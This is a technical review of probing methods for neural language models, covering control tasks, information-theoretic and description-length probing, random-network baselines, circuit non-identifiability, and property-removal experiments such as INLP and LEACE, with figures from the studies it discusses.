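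Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the control tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Stopping training early also had little effect on tagging. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity. Part of that increase is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer distinct words and the probe can't memorise the tags of words it never sees.

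The results favour simple probes less clearly on a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. Hewitt and Liang's control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. With dropout, its selectivity rose to 16.7. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

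Here the MLP is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, and some of that gap may reflect grammatical information that a bilinear probe can't extract. Even after tuning for selectivity, a two-layer MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%). Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice. The two control tasks also differ in difficulty, so the selectivities of 6.6 on dependencies and 26.0 on tags aren't comparable.

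### Two layers in a different order

Researchers often use probes to find out which layer of a network best represents a property. A linear probe tags words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. The probe still reaches 96.3% when random weights replace those of the trained upper layers, so by accuracy the second layer is hardly better than an untrained one.

The layers rank differently by selectivity, which is 31.4 for the second layer, 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the random weights. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which are easier to identify there because the layer is closer to the input. A probe on the second layer does nearly as well, so it must use something else, possibly a representation of the part of speech itself.

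This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Its accuracy on the real tags is lower, so its whole lead in selectivity comes from the control task, where the probe scores 65.2%, compared with 71.2% on the first layer. A layer that only made every word harder to identify would also gain selectivity this way. Hewitt and Liang present the result as an alternative to the usual explanation of the accuracy difference, not as a new ranking of the layers.

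### The case for using the best probe

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. According to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, this is a false choice. They propose that "encode" should refer to mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

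I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the tags, their average uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy, its average loss in bits when predicting the true tags, is never smaller than H(T | R) when measured over the whole distribution. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe brings this limit closer to the true value, so there is no reason to deliberately weaken the probe.

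The next step of the argument is more damaging to probing in general. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain information about the tags that the sentence lacks. If every word in every sentence also produces a unique list of activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so no information is lost either. The activations of BERT, the language model they studied, must then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself. This proof applies equally to random weights, so mutual information can't explain why Zhang and Bowman's language model did better than their random encoder.

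The two sides agree more than they seem to. Hewitt and Liang had already noted that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data could learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. They concluded that researchers should restrain the probe or at least measure its capacity. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need to define what it means for information to be easy to extract, but do not attempt a definition.

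Their experiments compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, in eleven languages. In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and a probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT had a clear advantage in only five languages, and in the other six its gain was zero or negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, since BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Some estimates were negative because the probes learned from limited data and could use the word more easily in its fastText form. On dependency labels, where context matters more, BERT gained in all eleven languages, by 1.2% to 12.2%.

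Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. On this task, no probe can reliably beat a lookup table that stores each training word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes having memorised its words. This objection is stronger against maximising selectivity than against reporting the control score next to the real one, since the control was meant to measure memorisation.

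They also disagree about what a particular error means. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this error less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that the network itself might not. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so it should mislead less. That answer works if the goal is to recover correct tags. But a more accurate probe can be a worse guide to which distinctions the network already encodes, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether that happened here.

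### Counting the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easy the information is to extract. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe can predict the tags, she only needs to send information about those it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to get it to him count as well.

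In the online code, Alice avoids sending the probe by letting Bob train his own. She sends the first block of tags without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on this block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct tags in the next one. With 45 tags, each tag in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. Later, a tag to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a tag with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014. Activations that let a probe learn from few examples therefore produce a short code, even if another set of activations leads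 to the same accuracy in the end.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP. Layer 0 in the table refers to ELMo's word vectors before the network adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
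| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Sending these 950,028 tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the control tags need more than five times as many bits as the real ones. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task because the vector for "fish" is the same in every sentence. No probe can then tell the noun from the verb, and the control tags never require that distinction. The code is still shorter for the real tags, because similar words tend to have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and a probe can use this after a few examples.

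A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and gives similar results. It also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each ended up with 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and with 272 and 260 for the control tags.

Code length also depends less than accuracy on how the researcher sets up the probe. Across ten combinations of probe depth and width, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the control task in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The code for the real tags at layer 1 was 87 to 96 kilobits long. Voita and Titov describe their measure as stable, which is fair for the real task and for identifying which task has the shorter code. But the code for the control tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, so the ratio of real to control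 code length still depends on the probe.

The real tags have the shorter code at ELMo's layer 1, but the difference between control and real code lengths is larger at layer 2. Both methods give this pattern. Layer 1 is therefore better if the criterion is how easy the tags are to extract, and layer 2 is better if one subtracts how easy it is to memorise words. Code length doesn't settle which layer is better, because that depends on whether the subtraction is justified.

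Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above its word vectors, on a different collection of texts. At the first layer, tagging accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, and their online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. The trained model usually had the shorter code on the six other tasks too. But for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits).

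Their theory is compatible with that of Pimentel and colleagues. On average, the bits saved by knowing the activations can't exceed the mutual information. But two sets of activations with the same mutual information can need codes of very different lengths, so code length can distinguish a trained network from a random one. The result also depends on the chosen type of probe and training procedure, not only on the activations. With a different type of probe, another layer might be easiest to read.

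### A probe that fails one test and passes another

Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reported results that are hard to reconcile with this description. They kept GPT-2 small fixed and trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the input, so that the model would produce the tag as its next token. This replaced the usual classifier trained on activations. They compared the method with a linear probe and an MLP probe, on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

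| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting looks like the ideal probe when judged against a random network, but it is the worst of the three methods by selectivity. It is the most accurate method on the trained model, and on the random one it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.58% accuracy.

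Li and colleagues explain the conflict by pointing to the last column, where the control score falls sharply for every method when the weights are random. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe can memorise a tag for "fish" only if it can recognise "fish" in the activations, and some networks make this easier than others. A high control score thus reflects both the probe's ability to memorise and the ease of identifying words, which had already complicated the comparison of ELMo's layers.

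A prefix works by steering the computations of the network that reads it. If a network with random weights has nothing useful to steer, the method will fail there however well it can memorise on a trained model. The 74.48% shows that it can memorise a great many arbitrary tags on a trained model, so its failure on the random network is not good evidence that it can't memorise. Li and colleagues mention a similar explanation for the failure and say the question needs further study. The random baseline also varies a lot between experiments. Zhang and Bowman's probe reached 93.8% on a random encoder, while the MLP here reached 47.89%, with a different architecture and only one pass through the training data.

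### Controls in 2026

Control tasks can still reveal that a high probe score is uninformative. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe for the colour of an object had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time on a Llama model, compared with 88.2% for control labels. The data contain only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover most of the answers whatever the activations contain. The colour results failed the same check for all six models in the study.

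The name "control task" now covers checks that measure different things, however. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question a random answer from A to D and tests the probe on questions left out of training. Memorising the training answers doesn't help with new questions, because their answers are also random, so a probe of any size should score about 25%. This control can therefore reveal a leak between training and test data, but not a probe's capacity to memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to numerical predictions by giving each short sequence of words a random value. It draws the values for training and test data separately, so its control has the same limitation.

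Other researchers use simpler controls or argue that they need none. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, probes that see only a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers, and classifiers that see only short letter sequences from the text. These classifiers give a floor like Garg's. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-based control tasks don't suit its linear probes for the letters inside words, because a probe that recognised only whole tokens would have no basis for an answer.

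The most useful adaptations start from a specific shortcut that a probe might use. When a model writes out its reasoning step by step, one such shortcut is a token's position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) prompted two ordinary instruction-following models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to reason before answering. They patched the activations at one token of the written reasoning into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe had to predict this label from the activations on questions outside its training data.

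Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to check this. For the first, they gave every token at the same position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every "fish" the same tag. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate. The scores are AUCs averaged over 25 tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

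| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that a probe can partly read a token's position from the activations. The second is more informative because it estimates how much position contributes to the real score. For Llama, the probe beats guessing by 0.34, and position accounts for about 0.05 of that. The real score exceeded the second control in all 50 combinations of task and model, although the margin was only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control on small networks that track brackets and other symbols. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, keeping each label at its position. On the bracket task, the control accuracy stayed near 24%, the accuracy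 expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

These controls rule out position as the main explanation, but not others, such as question difficulty. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffle labels among tokens that share a position but come from different questions, which also removes any tendency for some questions to have more recovering tokens than others. A probe that had learned to recognise easy questions could therefore beat both controls without being able to tell a recovering token from a failed one in the same piece of reasoning. Shuffling labels within each question, or computing the AUC separately for each question, would test this.

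## Probes compared with random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Although this network had learned nothing, some of its components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment from its activations better than chance.

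The active voxels in the dead fish were noise, and a correction for many tests removed them. The probe's success is different, because the activations of a random network really are associated with sentiment. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own list of numbers, e(word). Suppose a researcher averages these lists over a sentence of n words and trains a linear probe with weights w. The probe's score for the sentence is

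w · (1/n) Σ e(wordᵢ) = (1/n) Σ w · e(wordᵢ)

which is an average of one number per word. Training can give "dreadful" a low number and "superb" a high one, and that is enough to beat guessing. The random layers above the word vectors scramble this information but leave much of it readable.

### An earlier test on images

Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

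Plain gradients of the class score with respect to each pixel changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Two other methods multiply a gradient by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. Their maps of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

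Guided Backpropagation's maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this resemblance using a network with a single small filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

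Binder, Weber and colleagues object to ranking methods by this randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A map of pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps never look alike. And if only the upper layers are random, a good map should stay partly the same. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should be blank on the maps from before and after randomization. They also checked the maps by blurring parts of each image and measuring how the prediction changed, and Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients. Their point about lower layers is weaker when all the weights are random, and Guided Backpropagation fails the test in that case too. But their noise example shows that an explanation can change with the weights and still be worthless.

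### Ranking a trained network among random ones

The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* avoids the problem with noise by comparing how well explanations score, not how much they change. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random networks with the same architecture, and gives each resulting explanation a score. For a probe, the score can be its accuracy on held-out data; for a circuit, it can be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. The p-value is

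p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), the smallest p-value the formula can give. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe for every layer. The probes on all layers of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

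The first version of the paper used 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, and a layer could reach p < 0.05 only by beating all 20, so the negative result might only have meant that the test was too coarse. The version of November 2026 uses 100 random networks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099 and lets a layer pass even if four of them do at least as well. Still, no layer passed, so for every layer at least five random networks did at least as well as the trained one.

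This makes coarseness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an advantage of a point or two. In the first version, the trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers. A difference is hard to detect with film reviews because the choice of words reveals so much about the sentiment. The researchers suggest a contrasting task whose answer a linear probe can't get from the individual words. For example, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so a probe that only averages a number per word can't tell them apart.

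The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, but the other layers did not. The middle layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always chose the most common tag. These results agree with Zhang and Bowman's finding that training adds some grammatical information to what a random encoder already provides. They are weaker evidence about which layers hold that information, because each of BERT's 12 layers is a separate test. A Bonferroni correction would require p ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and no layer can reach that with fewer than 239 random networks.

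For the third task, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings (word vectors) and randomised only the layers above them. The score was R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. According to the first version, R² "decreased" from about 0.12 for the embeddings to 0.38 after the random layers, an error the later version fixes by correcting the first figure to 0.45. So the embeddings already contain a good deal of geographic information, and the random layers destroy some of it.

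The trained model's final layers beat the random baseline by about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the random networks differ from each other, so a gain of many standard deviations can still be small. If the standard deviation were 0.002 (an invented figure), the gain would be only 0.05 in R², and the researchers themselves call the improvement slight. They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. That conclusion requires the final layers to beat the embeddings' 0.45 as well as the random layers' 0.38, because trained layers could beat random ones just by losing less of the embeddings' information. Garg's letter counts, which reached 61%, are an even higher baseline, though the two analyses may differ in their details.

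### What each baseline leaves in place

The null hypothesis in these tests depends on what the researcher randomises.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a significant result means |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training made the property easier for the probe to read |
| Upper layers random, embeddings kept | The architecture, the text and the trained word vectors | Trained layers preserve or add more than random layers do |
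| Labels shuffled | The trained network and the text | The activations are associated with the labels |
| Activations randomly rotated | Everything that a linear probe can use | A linear probe can never be significant |

The ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels, and a random network can pass it. Adebayo and colleagues ran a different test, in which they shuffled the labels before training the network. The sentiment probes would presumably pass the permutation test at every layer, since they beat guessing so clearly, but they fail the comparison with random weights. For place names, randomizing all the weights means that geography in the embeddings counts as something the model learned, whereas keeping the trained embeddings makes it part of the baseline.

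*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends random rotations as a baseline that takes little compute, but they are useless for linear probes. If R is the rotation, h the list of activations and w the probe's weights, rotating the weights in the same way gives (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. Each of the B rotated copies then gets the same score as the original, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however good the probe is. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons together.

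Full randomisation of the weights leaves some room for such artifacts, although the researchers write that it leaves none. At a threshold of 0.05, a network that had learned nothing would pass up to 5% of the time. A significant result also doesn't show what training changed. Li and colleagues' MLP probe learned far more of the arbitrary control tags on the trained GPT-2 than on a random copy, probably because training makes words easier to recognise. With enough random copies, that gap would very probably be significant, even though GPT-2 can't have learned tags that someone drew at random years later. Random networks and control tasks detect different errors, so a study of probes has good reason to use both.

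### When several explanations fit equally well

The random-network test addresses only part of what the researchers think is wrong. They argue that many false findings stem from non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More data of the same kind will then make each explanation more likely to pass its test but won't help anyone choose between them.

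One example is a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often judge a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes this test, because A still copies the input. The circuit containing only B and the one containing both also pass. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

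A different experiment does distinguish the circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The B-only circuit wrongly predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts both results correctly. The researchers knew which interventions to try in this example because they had designed the network. In a large model, finding the interventions that separate the candidates is an open problem.

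Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

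They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

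These totals overstate the disagreement. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes a new circuit, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so many circuits can get all of them right. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the circuits in a language model this way, so the extent of the problem in language models is unknown.

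Interventions alone don't remove the problem, because the researcher must first decide where in the activations to intervene. Suppose an algorithm for the indirect object task has a variable that records which of the two names the sentence repeats. To test whether a model computes this variable, a researcher copies the corresponding part of the activations from one prompt into another and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. To find this part, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that the variable has its own entries. Most studies allow only linear maps.

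*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested maps more flexible than linear ones. With a small neural network as the map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out prompts, even though they can't do the task at all. A trained model with a perfect score would tie with all of these models in the random-network test and get p = 1. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained, so the comparison with random networks is still informative for linear maps.

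Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under a few assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, on whether pairs of inputs are equal, the score for one candidate algorithm stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. The dispute over powerful probes now extends to these maps. Sutter's coauthor Tiago Pimentel had argued in 2020 against deliberately weakening probes. He and his colleagues now conclude that there is no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be without some assumption about how networks encode information.

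Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may not always be necessary for predicting or controlling a network's behaviour. Several explanations might do equally well, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the same motions. But explanations are interchangeable only for the predictions on which they agree. In the network with two copies of X, the A-only circuit predicts the output perfectly in normal use, but switching off A to stop the behaviour would change nothing, because B would still pass the input on.

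## Properties a probe can read but the model may not use

A probe can beat both a control task and a random network on a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Networks carry a lot of information that doesn't affect their outputs, and a probe detects it just as well as information that does.

### Training data in which tense never varies

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a network to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs, they used only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network decide. They trained a second network on an equally large random sample of all the pairs, where tense varies. Then they trained probes on both networks to tell past from present tense. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's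 subject is singular or plural, and again for its object.

These are the probe accuracies for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training | Varied, word vectors learned from scratch | Constant, word vectors learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
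| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Across four kinds of network and three properties, the probes did slightly worse with the constant property in 10 of 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.8 points, while the probes beat guessing by 22 to 33 points. Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. Accuracy fell sharply when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, but it stayed above 60% even for constant properties.

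A parser had sorted the sentences by tense, but its labels matched those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units.

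The network trained on varied text may well use tense, but the probe's accuracy can't show that it does, because the accuracy is almost the same for a network that did not need to use tense.

### Erasing a property from BERT

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

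1. Run BERT on text with known labels, such as parts of speech, and save the activations of its last layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
3. Project out the directions that the classifier uses. For one direction w of length 1, this replaces each list of activations h with h − (w · h)w, which has no component along w.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label. This procedure is known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP).
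5. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
6. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
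|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries better than dependency labels, yet removing the boundaries did not harm the model's predictions, while removing the dependency labels ruined them. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.87). The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy, recomputed from the table, is about −0.09. But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant,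 so the high p-value is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The contrast between particular rows of the table is better evidence.

Word accuracy also drops more when more directions are removed, across the whole range from 738 down to 22. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves just 30. Comparing with random removal partly corrects for this. By that comparison, the 45 part-of-speech tags matter most. Removing them lowers accuracy by 44 points more than random removal does, while removing dependency labels lowers it by only 5 points more.

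The most convincing evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is the kind of mistake it made after that information was removed from its activations. In a version of the experiment with the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". General damage to the activations would not obviously produce this pattern.

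The result for phrase boundaries depends on the test setup. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also found a larger effect when they removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers than from the last layer. BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer, where a probe can still find it.

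### Selective units in image networks

Researchers have also compared decoding with ablation in single units, the individual entries of a network's activations. A unit is selective for a class of images if it responds more to that class than to others. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe.) Earlier studies had found that ablating highly selective units often did little harm. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using four image classifiers.

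For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how selective the units were and how active they were on average. They trained a probe on each group. Separately, they set all the units in each group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

Probes did best on selective groups, including units that responded more to other classes than to the target. Ablating units that favoured other classes had no effect on recognising the target. Ablating units that were both selective and highly active harmed recognition most. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, ablating this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, ablating a group never lowered its rank by more than 60 places in any layer.

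Selective units can matter, but selectivity alone is a poor guide to which ones do. Activity may appear to matter partly because of the method, since setting a very active unit to zero changes the network more than doing the same to a unit already near zero. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would make the comparison fairer.

### Removing more than the property

If word accuracy falls after a researcher removes a property, the cause may be other information removed with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when some entries of the activations contain only the property and a probe could reach 100% accuracy with these alone. The probe may still use other entries that correlate with the property if they help it separate the most difficult examples by a wider margin.

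A made-up example with two entries shows the consequence. The first entry encodes a person's profession and the second their gender, and a classifier predicts the profession from the sign of the first entry alone. Because profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the probe for gender learns the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and not (0, 1). Consider two people with the same profession, at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out w moves them to

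(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

Removing gender makes the classifier give the first person the wrong profession. A researcher who saw accuracy fall would conclude that the classifier had used gender, though it never had. Removing random directions as a control doesn't reveal the error, because they aren't aligned with profession in the way the gender direction is.

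As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. This restored word accuracy to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, but accuracy reached only 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency information had also removed other information.

There are now more precise ways to remove a property. *LEACE* (2023) introduced one that erases everything a linear classifier could use while changing the activations much less than INLP does. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The figures are word accuracies, again starting from 94.1%.

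| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so the original evidence for those two properties was unreliable. With LEACE, removing each of the three properties still has an effect, but the drop for dependency labels shrinks from 85 points to 7. Most of the damage in the original experiment therefore came from removing information other than the property being tested.

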